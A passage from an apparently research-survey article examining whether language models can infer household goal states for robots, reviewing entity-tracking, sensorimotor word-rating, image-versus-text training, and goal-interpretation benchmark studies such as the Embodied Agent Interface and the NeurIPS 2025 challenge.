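The text always determines the correct label, even when that label is "unknown", so a perfect score is 100%. The probes closed 30% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for single beakers, and 83% for objects in the adventures. Most of this came from pretraining on ordinary text, since T5 without the fine-tuning still scored 74.1% for beakers and 94.3% for objects. Li, Nye and Andreas also found that editing the models' internal representations predictably changed the text they generated.

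The scores for whole scenes are more concerning, because many household goals involve several objects. "Clear the table" requires a correct record of everything on it, and small errors about each object add up.

The models in that study are old and small, and later models do better. Earlier research had found reliable tracking only in large models trained on a lot of program code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that the demands of the tests may explain this result. Using natural-sounding stories, it found reliable tracking in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and some models were more accurate than people. Both people and models became less accurate as the situations became more complicated. Replacing the objects with made-up words or improbable things made little difference. This check matters because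 a model that only guesses where things usually are would place the milk in the fridge regardless of the story.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models with descriptions of objects in numbered boxes, each followed by a question about what one box contained. The models gathered the relevant facts when they reached the question, rather than updating the boxes step by step as they read. Their mechanism for handling the removal of an object was fragile, and the researchers could predict its failures. Housework often involves removing objects, so a robot's model might correctly report what is in a drawer after somebody fills it but make mistakes after somebody takes something out.

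Consistency is a further problem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave language models statements about how three people were sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements allowed only one arrangement. Their compression test checks whether a model judges further statements the same way after two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 passed only 21% of the time, even with just five further statements per test. If its errors were spread evenly, it would have contradicted itself on about 27% of those statements. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence about them, but the test could easily be adapted to goals by checking whether two descriptions of the same kitchen lead a model to the same goal state.

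### From the board to the kitchen

Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network can learn from text alone to track a hidden state and use it. It is weaker evidence that a network can do the same for a kitchen, because household text is less complete. An Othello transcript fully determines the board, since every game starts from the same position, every change follows from a recorded move, and the rules never vary. Household text rarely determines the state of a room. It leaves out where most things started, and people move things without writing it down.

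This lowers the ceiling for any model. Suppose a log places the mug on the table at eight in the morning, and in each hour there is a 10% chance that somebody moves it without recording it. The chance that nobody has touched it by four in the afternoon is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

If the log leaves out that the mug was moved, a perfect reader will still answer "on the table" and be right only when somebody has put it back, which is less than half the time. A model with the same score could be tracking the mug flawlessly. But if the log records that Ana put the mug in the sink at noon, and the model still sends the robot to the table, the error is in the model rather than the log.

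The moves of an Othello game determine the state of every square, so success at Othello provides no evidence that a network can recognise what its text leaves open. The text adventures are a better guide because some of their facts were undetermined. For example, a player who has found an old key may not yet know whether it fits the door. For a robot, "unknown" is often the most useful entry in the record, since it is a reason to look before choosing where to put something.

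A model also has to learn the consequences of events from its training data. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games that all follow the same flipping rule. There are fewer written accounts of what happens to soup when a person tips the bowl, and reporting bias distorts the ones that exist. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that general-purpose systems will have at most a "local" world model, which works only for some kinds of input. A language model could track boxes and keys very well but miss that a closed window keeps the cat out.

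The comparison with Othello works best for a robot that keeps a written log. If a camera produces a full list of what is in the kitchen and the robot then records each of its own actions, the text nearly determines the kitchen's state until someone else comes in. A mistake about "put the mug back" would then be a fair sign that the model had failed to track the mug. Once other people are in the kitchen, the log goes out of date, and the robot needs a new list before anyone can tell whether the model misread the goal or lacked information.

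## Comparisons with human ratings and with models trained on images

Text-trained models make many mistakes about colours and directions, but so do some models trained on images. If missing senses cause the mistakes, a text-trained model's judgements should differ from people's mainly on sensory matters, and training on images should reduce the difference. Researchers have tested both predictions.

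### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists measure how words relate to the senses by asking many people to rate them. For the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, 3,500 people together rated 39,707 English words. They scored from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience each thing through six senses (the usual five plus sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. The Glasgow norms contain ratings of 5,553 words on features that don't refer to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is.

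Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to four models in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. The researchers used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms for the sensory and motor features. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

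They then ran a similarity analysis like the one for colour words, but on each word's list of ratings instead of its activations. The table gives the average correlation with individual raters.

| Features | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 and Gemini, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Sensory | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Motor | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Xu and colleagues describe performance declining from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, but in the table GPT-4 did equally well on non-sensory and sensory features, and the Google models did equally badly on sensory and motor ones.

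The correlations look low partly because individual raters also disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether each model agreed with people less than people agree with each other. They found no evidence that GPT-4 did so on any of the seven non-sensory features, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five body parts. One of those two was the hand and arm, which matter most for housework. The other three models were below the level of agreement among people on every sense and body part.

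Some of the motor gap may come from differences in how the questions were presented. The human raters saw a picture of the five body parts, which Xu and colleagues replaced with a written description for the models. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which tested mostly text-only models on the same norms, left out the body-part ratings for this reason. Still, "hand/arm" is easy to understand without a picture. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people seldom describe movements in text, or because motor concepts depend more on having a body.

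### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, generally gave ratings closer to people's than their text-only predecessors did. Xu and colleagues tested whether this improvement was greater for features related to vision. For each of the 18 features, they measured how strongly people's ratings correlate with their ratings for vision. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 and Gemini had improved more on the features with stronger correlations. The strength of the correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

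The models differ in much more than whether they were trained on images, however. GPT-4 is a later and generally stronger model than GPT-3.5, and the companies have not published enough about their training to isolate one cause. Two other results from the same study count against images as the main cause. Xu and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each model fell short of human agreement. GPT-4's largest improvement over GPT-3.5 was on taste, which photographs don't record, and the shortfall there went from 2.79 to 0.05. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

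The six matched pairs that Yang and colleagues selected allow a better comparison. They tested 30 models, including these pairs, on more than 1,700 items. One test checked whether a model's activations for a sensory word such as "dry" are closer to those for a synonym ("waterless") than to those for an antonym ("wet"). Training on images did not consistently improve scores on this test, and BERT, which was trained only on text, scored highest. The other test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when your hands are behind your back. The table shows the results for four pairs, with the text-only model's score first.

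| Pair | All questions | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B and LLaVA 1.6 | 38.3% → 41.6% | 32.6% → 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B and LLaVA 1.6 | 43.0% → 45.6% | 31.4% → 35.9% |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.4% → 51.0% | 39.9% → 41.7% |
| Qwen2 72B and Qwen2-VL 72B | 62.3% → 63.9% | 52.8% → 54.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the image-trained models have no clear advantage. The image-trained model did score higher than the text-only model in all four pairs, by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the gain was slightly larger on visual questions, so training on images may have helped a little. But the average gain was only about 6% of the gap between the text-only models and people, who scored 86%.

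All the models did worst on the visual questions. Many of those questions ask what happens when somebody folds, flips or rotates a shape, which takes more reasoning than comparing the skins of fruit, so the low scores don't necessarily come from a lack of sight.

The two studies are compatible. Xu and colleagues found that two newer models trained partly on images give words ratings closer to people's. Yang and colleagues found that adding images to an existing language model does little to improve its answers to written questions about the senses. Neither study compared a large model trained with images from the start with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

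*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) made a small-scale comparison of this kind. Before training a small model on text, it used features from an image encoder to set the model's starting vectors for words that label things in pictures. After training on 10 million words, the model did consistently better than a matched text-only model on the properties of objects. Large models train on far more text, which could teach them the same properties.

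Alternatively, a model may learn from images but use what it learned only when it is given a picture. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A failure of Imagination* by asking models to count how many rectangles and how many trapeziums a short program draws. The programs drew the shapes one line at a time, in shuffled order. Two image-trained models, from the Qwen2.5 and Pixtral families, did far better when they received the finished drawing than when they received only the code. With only the code, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, and probes detected no more visual structure in their activations.

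The researchers then trained one of the image-trained models to produce the activations it would have had on seeing the drawing, using only the code. It then counted shapes from code more accurately, even in drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on drawings with at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the study used only one artificial task. But a robot's model that receives a written list of coordinates is in a similar position, and this evidence suggests that earlier training on photographs of kitchens would not by itself help it work out what the room looks like.

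### Knowing a property and bringing it to mind

Unlike a rating task, an instruction usually doesn't name the property that matters, so it is important whether a model mentions that property unprompted.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A language model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and word associations. The researchers then correlated how often each noun's answers fell into each category for models and for people. No model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models did no better, and the text-only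 Llama 3.1 70B scored highest.

The limit of 0.37 applies only to abstract words, and household instructions are mostly about concrete things. In a second experiment, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53 on concrete words, which is better but still well below the human figure of over 0.9.

The same models did much better at rating nouns. Across 751 nouns and 14 features, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in its appendix, so the best model was either somewhat below people or almost level with them. The table shows some of the results for the five sensory features and the only motor feature, which is how much a word relates to one's own movement.

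| Model | Sensory | Own movement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B (text-only) | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (also trained on images) | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The leading models of early 2026 were good at rating sensory features but still poor at rating movement, which fits the weak motor scores that Xu and colleagues found in models from 2023. The Qwen models are further evidence against a lack of training images as the cause, because the text-only model did far better on sensory features than the one trained on images. At 4 billion parameters, the text-only Qwen3 was again ahead on sensory features, but by less (0.32 against 0.19).

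Listing what comes to mind about an abstract noun is a different task from interpreting an instruction. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to a robot's, giving models a written description of a scene and asking about the things in it by category. For example, the description might mention a dog and the question might ask whether there are any mammals. A model got credit only if it said yes to the right category and no to four wrong ones.

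Qin and colleagues tested seven matched pairs of models using only text, and in six pairs the image-trained model did better than the text-only one. But when asked directly about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models in each pair also arranged concepts internally in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images improves how a model uses its knowledge of categories but leaves that knowledge largely unchanged.

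Image-trained models may do better for reasons other than the images themselves. Developers train these models to answer questions about scenes, and that practice could also help with written scenes. However, Qin and colleagues found that the image-trained model did better on categories whose members look alike. This tendency was weaker in its text-only counterpart, but the two estimates (0.52 and 0.23, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17) are too uncertain to establish a difference.

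A household robot told to "put the fruit in the bowl" must take the same step if its list of objects contains apples and a lemon but not the word "fruit". A model that correctly classifies a lemon as a fruit can still leave it on the counter.

A model that leaves the chair off its list of goal conditions for the hot pan may still have learned that children climb. Asking it separately about climbing, heat and sharp edges could recover the missing conditions. In an experiment, however, a question that mentions climbing no longer tests whether the model would include it unprompted.

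### Narrowing the gap without new senses

Developers can bring a model's ratings closer to people's by training it on human ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 words for all 11 Lancaster features. On 1,572 other words, the model's correlation with people in a similarity analysis rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on ratings from Dutch speakers raised the score for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the motor score from 0.105 to 0.345.

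The improvement may come more from learning how people use a rating scale than from learning about the senses. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, even though the model accepts images. A model that can describe photographs can presumably tell roughly which things people can see, so it was probably using the scale differently from the human raters. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples would correct that without teaching the model much about sight. Consistent with this explanation, the model's ratings barely improved when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions instead.

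Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on their own questions. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 58% to 79% on questions it had not seen, while the Qwen2 models did not improve significantly. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% on questions about colour attributes, where people scored 66%, which suggests that it had learned the question writers' conventions. On the three kinds of question that involve spatial reasoning, it averaged 67%, compared with 91% for people.

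A prompt can also make a text-only model's activations more like those of a model trained on images or sound, without further training. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and told them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene. They compared the models' activations with those of an encoder trained only on images and another trained only on sound, by counting how many of each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model were also neighbours in the encoder. The instruction to see brought the largest model closer to the image encoder, and the instruction to hear brought it closer to the sound encoder.

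This worked only when the model went on to write about the scene. The match weakened when the researchers removed the sensory words from its text, and adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse. So the model has to come up with details that suit the scene, and the instruction prompts it to do so.

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 14B answer questions about pictures from captions alone. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy only slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%. Yang and colleagues found about the same gain from training on actual images, though on a different test.

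Using such a prompt on a robot carries a risk. The model may add a detail to the kitchen scene that the description doesn't give, such as the pan's handle pointing towards the wall. This would make the scene more vivid, but the robot might then not check where the handle points.

### What a rating leaves out

Suppose a user hands a robot a wine glass and says "grip it gently". The goal state includes a force strong enough to hold the glass but too weak to break it, and that range depends on the glass. The Lancaster norms record how much people associate a word with the hand. "Grip", "squeeze" and "crush" would presumably all get high ratings, so a model could match the human ratings perfectly without distinguishing a safe grip from a destructive one.

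The 2026 models' low scores for movement also don't show that those models would misread the instruction. Text contains plenty of advice about handling glasses and eggs, and a model could follow that advice even if it gave odd answers about how much the word "glass" relates to its own movement.

An agent that learns words through action can also arrange their meanings much as text models do. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent on 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", in a small grid world. The agent learned what the words meant only by imitating successful actions. Its arrangement of the instructions matched those of text models such as Llama with a score of 0.70 to 0.73, where 1 is the maximum. The instructions combined only six phrases, six colours and three objects, so shared words may account for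 part of the match. The agent also learned when to turn, stop and pick something up, and the comparison doesn't test whether a text model could specify any of that.

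## Turning instructions into formal goals

Experiments with word ratings, probes and board games test abilities that goal interpretation depends on, but they didn't require the model to produce a goal state. In a more direct test, the model receives a written description of a household scene and an instruction, then lists the conditions that must hold once the instruction has been carried out. The test involves no visual perception or physical action, so a wrong answer must come from the interpretation, the output format or the answer key.

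### A goal that a planner can use

The Embodied Agent Interface, a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues, describes a scene through facts about its objects, each either true or false. Some facts are about the state of one object, such as is-open(cabinet1), and others are about relations between objects, such as is-on(rag0, window3). The model has to write the goal in the same vocabulary.

The goal is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens in what order. The models only have to write formulas of a simple form:

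g = a₁ then … then a_k then (p₁ ∧ … ∧ p_ℓ)

Each a is an action the agent has to perform, each p is a fact that has to hold in the final state, and ∧ means "and". The actions are included because some tasks don't change the final state. For example, the only way to check whether a robot petted the cat is to check whether it touched the cat.

Some goals, such as keeping a hot pan out of a child's reach until it cools, can't be expressed as a list of facts about one moment. Li and colleagues left out the operators for "always" and "until", so a formula can't require something to stay true.

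The tasks come from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

| | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 338 | 100 |
| Object states in the goals | 340 | 153 |
| Relations in the goals | 299 | 520 |
| Actions in the goals | 162 | none |

BEHAVIOR has always defined success by the final state, and its goals can be met in more than one way. If the task is to put one apple in each of two jars, the scoring accepts either apple in either jar. The average BEHAVIOR task has 4,164 acceptable versions of its goal. VirtualHome's own evaluation checked only that a program of actions ran, not what state it produced. Annotators therefore presumably had to work out later what final state each activity was meant to achieve, so VirtualHome's goals depend more on their judgement.

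### Scoring a load of dishes

Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, a November study that uses the VirtualHome tasks, give the example "wash dishes with dishwasher". The reference goal, which serves as the answer key, has five conditions:

```
CLOSED(dishwasher)
ON(dishwasher)
ON(plate, dishwasher)
ON(cup, dishwasher)
ON(dish_soap, dishwasher)
```

With one object, ON means switched on. With two, it gives the position of the first.

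Suppose a model writes the first four conditions and forgets the soap. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference goal, here 4/4 = 1. Recall is the share of the reference conditions that the model found, here 4/5 = 0.8. F1 combines the two. If c conditions are correct, e are extra and m are missing, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + e + m) = 8 / (8 + 0 + 1) = 0.889

Omitting the cup as well would lower F1 to 6/8 = 0.75. For the whole benchmark, the evaluator adds up the counts over all instructions before applying the formula.

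F1 gives every condition the same weight. A model that includes the soap but leaves out switching the dishwasher on also scores 0.889, although the plates would then not be washed at all, whereas without soap they would be washed badly.

The reference goal doesn't require the dishes to be clean, so all five of its conditions can hold the moment the machine starts. A model that added two conditions, a clean plate and a clean cup, would produce a goal closer to what the user wants but score 10/12 = 0.833, lower than the model that omitted the soap. Read literally, the reference goal also requires the plate to be on top of a closed dishwasher.

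### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues tested 18 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 on BEHAVIOR, at 82.7%, but scored only 33.0% on VirtualHome. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest VirtualHome score, at 42.7%. These models are now old, but the gap between the simulators is still informative.

Claude scored low on VirtualHome mainly because it listed too many conditions. Its recall was 69.6% and its precision was 21.7%. The reference goals contain 801 conditions, so Claude found about 557 of them. Given its precision, it must have written about 2,570 conditions in total, or 7.6 per instruction, compared with the annotators' 2.4.

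BEHAVIOR's instructions may state more of the goal than VirtualHome's do. In one of them, the user asks the robot to clean the trays, the bowl and the refrigerator with a rag and leave the rag next to the sink. That sentence describes much of the goal state, so a model can produce much of the formal goal by translating it piece by piece. A VirtualHome task may be called just "Drink" or "Work", so the model has to decide what counts as finishing it.

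### What the models got wrong

Many of the extra conditions were steps toward the goal. For "Drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer and water in a glass. A person may well open the freezer to get a drink, but a planning program given this goal will leave the freezer open.

The reference goals aren't consistent with common sense on this point either. *NeSyPr* (2025), a study that builds on the benchmark's files, lists a VirtualHome goal in which food is in a freezer that is plugged in and open. A model that listed the door as closed would lose a point. Nothing about freezers explains why an open door is required here but counted as a mistake in the other task.

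Models also left out conditions that the instructions didn't state. For "serve a meal", every model wrote that the chicken should be on the table, whereas the reference has it on a plate. For "cleaning sneakers", every model omitted the condition that the gym shoes be on the floor. Li and colleagues attribute these omissions to reporting bias too, and observe that models tend to translate instructions word by word instead of working out what they mean in the scene. The chicken example is convincing, since few people want food served directly on the table. The sneakers example is less convincing, because someone who asks for clean shoes would hardly mind finding them on a shelf.

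Li and colleagues further report that relations are harder than object states. The BEHAVIOR scores, in per cent, support this only in part.

| Model | Recall, states | Recall, relations | F1, states | F1, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.8 | 76.7 | 93.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.4 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 71.6 |
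| o1-mini | 90.8 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 76.9 |
| o1-preview | 94.8 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 82.8 |

All six models missed relations more often than states. But every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had lower precision on states than on relations, and three had a higher F1 on relations. On VirtualHome, four of the six had lower recall on relations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro found only 7.2% of them.

For a robot, recall usually matters more than precision. An unnecessary condition may waste time or leave a door open, but a planner doesn't try to satisfy a condition that is missing from the goal. For example, if the goal omits "handle turned inwards", the pan's handle ends up wherever the gripper leaves it.

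### Misunderstanding or convention?

A score of 33% could mean that the model misunderstood two thirds of the goals, or that the model and the annotators tend to write the same goal differently.

Malformed output is a third possible explanation, and it is easy to test. In *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning*, Demirhan and Zadrozny (2026) used the benchmark's official prompts and had the model retry whenever its output was malformed or incomplete. GPT-4.1 scored 78.7% on BEHAVIOR, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 22.1% on VirtualHome. Given the retries, malformed output can't be the main reason for the low VirtualHome score.

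The vocabulary doesn't seem to be the problem either. When Li and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reference goal and asked for a series of actions, its plans achieved the goal in about 76% of VirtualHome tasks and 60% of BEHAVIOR tasks, even though its goal interpretation was much worse in VirtualHome. A model that didn't know what "closed" or "on" meant in VirtualHome would have trouble bringing those states about.

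Researchers who tried to raise the scores ran into the conventions. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EAI Challenge in NeurIPS 2025*, noticed that the models' reasoning pointed to conflicting information in the prompts. Errors remained on BEHAVIOR after they improved the prompts, because some problems had one specific answer that a system could match only by overfitting to that problem. Another team found that the reference goals for "wash clothes" do not always require the clothes to end up clean. No one could tell from the instruction alone whether the annotators had required this, though leaving it out might be defensible, since washing is an activity and doesn't always succeed.

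### What 274 examples changed

If the low scores come from convention, a model should improve quickly once it has seen how the annotators write goals. Lei and Liang's study is the best test of this. They fine-tuned the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on 274 VirtualHome records from 21 kinds of task. They then tested it on 68 records from five other kinds, namely having a drink, listening to music, changing the TV channel, and washing dishes by hand or in a dishwasher. No task name or complete goal appeared in both sets.

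They then added a ranking stage. An earlier version of the model had generated nine goals for each instruction, some of them identical. Further training on such goals taught the model to give better ones a higher probability, and it chose the one with the highest. The table shows F1 on the 68 test records. The last column gives the score for the best of the generated goals, which Lei and Liang picked out using the reference, something a robot couldn't do.

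| Conditions | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and ranked | Best goal generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.258 | 0.716 | 0.736 | 0.823 |
| Object states | 0.328 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.957 |
| Relations | 0.173 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.752 |
| Actions | 0.253 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 0.692 |

Fine-tuning closed 62% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. At the benchmark's average of 2.4 conditions per instruction, the training records contain only about 650 conditions. From these, the model probably learned little about plates, freezers or televisions that it hadn't already learned from its original training text, but it could easily have learned which conditions the annotators include and when to stop adding more.

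Another result from the study fits this explanation. Lei and Liang expanded the untrained model's prompt with hints about which states and relations are possible in the scene and what follows from them. The model's score fell from 0.258 to 0.199. The hints should have raised the score if the model had mainly lacked such facts.

The 62% is only a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall is convention. It could be too low, because the remaining errors may also reflect conventions, particularly ones that the annotators applied inconsistently, which a model can't learn from examples. It could also be too high, because some of what the examples taught, such as the difference between a step and a result, is part of interpreting a goal. Even if a few hundred examples are enough to teach that difference, it isn't arbitrary, since a robot whose model ignores it will leave freezers open.

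The test set is small, and Lei and Liang inspected it repeatedly during the project. They also trained with only one random seed, so the gain of 0.020 from ranking may be noise. The rise from 0.258 to 0.716 is much too large to be noise.

Fine-tuning closed 82% of the gap for object states but only 52% for relations. The remaining relation errors are the most likely to be real misreadings, such as leaving the soap out of the dishwasher. Even for relations, though, the model had often generated a better goal than the one it chose. With the earlier ranking model, Lei and Liang found that the chosen goal had exactly the right relations in 38 of the 68 records. In 19 others, the model had also generated a goal with better relations but usually failed to choose it. In the last 11, none of its goals had better relations than the one it chose.

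A human score would settle the matter. A second group of people could write formal goals from the same instructions and vocabulary, without seeing the reference goals. If they also scored around 0.3, the untrained models' results on VirtualHome would not be evidence of misunderstanding, but if they scored 0.8, most of the gap would need another explanation.

### The 2025 competition

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 used the same benchmark and attracted 58 teams. The organisers' report, by Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, gives these F1 scores for goal interpretation, in per cent:

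| System | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 (first place) | 65.4 | 99.6 |
| SingaX (second place) | 64.5 | 86.2 |
| CtrlAct (third place) | 48.2 | 83.2 |
| nju-lamda12 (innovation award) | 57.9 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without adaptation | 37.8 | 85.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly better on VirtualHome than Gemini 1.5 Pro had in 2024 (36.2%), although the test sets differ. The winners scored much higher with small models. In the slides for *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*, Pradeep and Sreekala (2025) report 65.2% on VirtualHome for a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. To make the training data, they had a large model write answers, scored them with the official evaluator, and returned the error messages to the large model for up to eight rounds of correction. A 4-billion-parameter model is unlikely to know more about households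 than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, and Bao and colleagues credit the team's success to learning the evaluator's implicit criteria.

SingaX, the team of Niu and colleagues, reached almost the same VirtualHome score without any training. They gave a language model the evaluator's error logs and had it turn them into rules, checklists and templates for common tasks, which they added to the prompt. At test time, they also took answers from three different models and had another model choose among them. The underlying models can't have lacked much of the relevant knowledge, since telling them what the evaluator expected was enough to bring it out. (The templates may have contained some of the answers, though.)

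Pradeep and Sreekala sampled four goals from GPT-5-mini and kept only the conditions that enough of them shared, which raised its score from 50.9% to 55.3%. This works because unnecessary conditions vary more from sample to sample than necessary ones. Having a model first answer in plain language and then restate the answer in the required format added about 6%, so part of the difficulty comes from interpreting and formalising at the same time.

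The hidden test set may not have been entirely new. Bao and colleagues describe six newly annotated scenarios, but they count 3,204 conditions in the hidden set, exactly four times the 801 in the public VirtualHome set. The numbers of states, relations, actions and steps are also exactly four times the public ones. If the hidden set repeated public tasks, some systems may have memorised answers. Memorising can't fully explain the VirtualHome results, where the best system still missed or added many conditions. But the possibility makes the 99.6% on BEHAVIOR harder to interpret, so Lei and Liang's split by kind of task is safer evidence.

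The scores above come from older models, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 interpret goals. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and even Lei and Liang's study from November 2026 tests Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out in 2024. *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026* (2026) announced a follow-up competition that covers only VirtualHome and was due to name its winners in June 2026.

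### Models that had only text

Nine of the 18 models in the 2024 study were trained on images as well as text, so a lack of images can't explain all the errors. Seven were trained only on text, and the training of the other two, OpenAI's o1 models, is less clear. The text-only models averaged 26.4% on VirtualHome and 52.3% on BEHAVIOR, compared with 30.9% and 72.5% for the nine trained on images.

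The gap between text-only and image-trained models on BEHAVIOR is probably due more to general ability than to image training. Within the text-only Llama 3 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score from 28.3% to 70.9%, an increase about twice the size of that gap. The two strongest text-only models, Mistral Large (74.3%) and Llama 3 70B, beat three of the image-trained models, including Claude 3 Sonnet (69.4%).

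Cohere's Command R scored 36.7% on VirtualHome, the best result of any text-only model and second overall to o1-preview. On BEHAVIOR, it scored 36.0% and came second to last. Such different rankings are hard to explain by the model's ability to interpret household goals, which is another reason not to treat the VirtualHome scores as a measure of understanding.

Reasoning before answering seems to help text-only models too. Lei and Liang report a VirtualHome score of 0.318 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.434 for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through the problem first. The second score is about the same as o1-preview's, although the scoring procedures differ slightly.

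Text-only models also list too many conditions. Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, measured an F1 of 24.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on VirtualHome. They report a precision of 49% and a recall of 16%, but the two labels must have been switched, because their breakdown shows recall of at least 28% for every type of condition. With the labels corrected, the model found about half of the reference conditions, and only about one in six of the conditions it wrote was in the reference goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also trained on images, showed the same pattern with higher scores.

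The best VirtualHome scores after adaptation also come from models in text-only families. Pradeep and Sreekala's 4-billion-parameter model is from the Qwen3 series, though some of the answers it was trained on probably came from GPT-5-mini, which accepts images. Lei and Liang trained Qwen2.5 on the annotators' own goals, so its rise to 0.736 did not depend on answers from a model that accepts images.

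Replacing the written scene with photographs tests perception as well. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL write both the starting scene and the goal from images and an instruction. A camera on a robot arm took one set of images as it moved around stacks of coloured blocks. The weaker model mainly struggled to see how the objects were arranged. The stronger model could mostly do this in simple scenes but still struggled to combine several views of a complicated one.

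## Robots trained on images and movement that ignore the instruction

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements, often repeat the task they practised in a scene even when told to do a different one. These models help test whether text-trained models misread goals because they lack senses. If that is the cause, a robot with cameras and many hours of practice should do better.

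### From a vision-language model to a robot

Developers usually start with an existing vision-language model. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) used PaliGemma, which joins a language model of about 2 billion parameters to an image encoder of 400 million. Such a model already outputs tokens, so the simplest way to make it output movements is to represent them as tokens. For its robot arm, *CAST* divided the possible movements into small steps and added 512 tokens to the vocabulary for these steps.

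Other designs output numbers directly. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenVLA-OFT as an example, and describes the π models from the company Physical Intelligence as using flow matching. Flow matching turns random numbers, over several steps, into a short series of movements.

The model then learns by imitation. Each training example contains camera images, an instruction and the movements an expert made, and training adjusts the parameters until the model's movements resemble the expert's. Training rewards using the instruction only if doing so helps the model match those movements. If the scene with the striped tablecloth always comes with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate, the model can copy the expert perfectly from the images alone.

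Glossop and colleagues describe the problem using conditional mutual information, I(a; ℓ | o), which measures how much the instruction ℓ helps predict the action a when the image o is already known. With one task per scene, this quantity is close to zero, and the model can learn to ignore language, an outcome known as posterior collapse.

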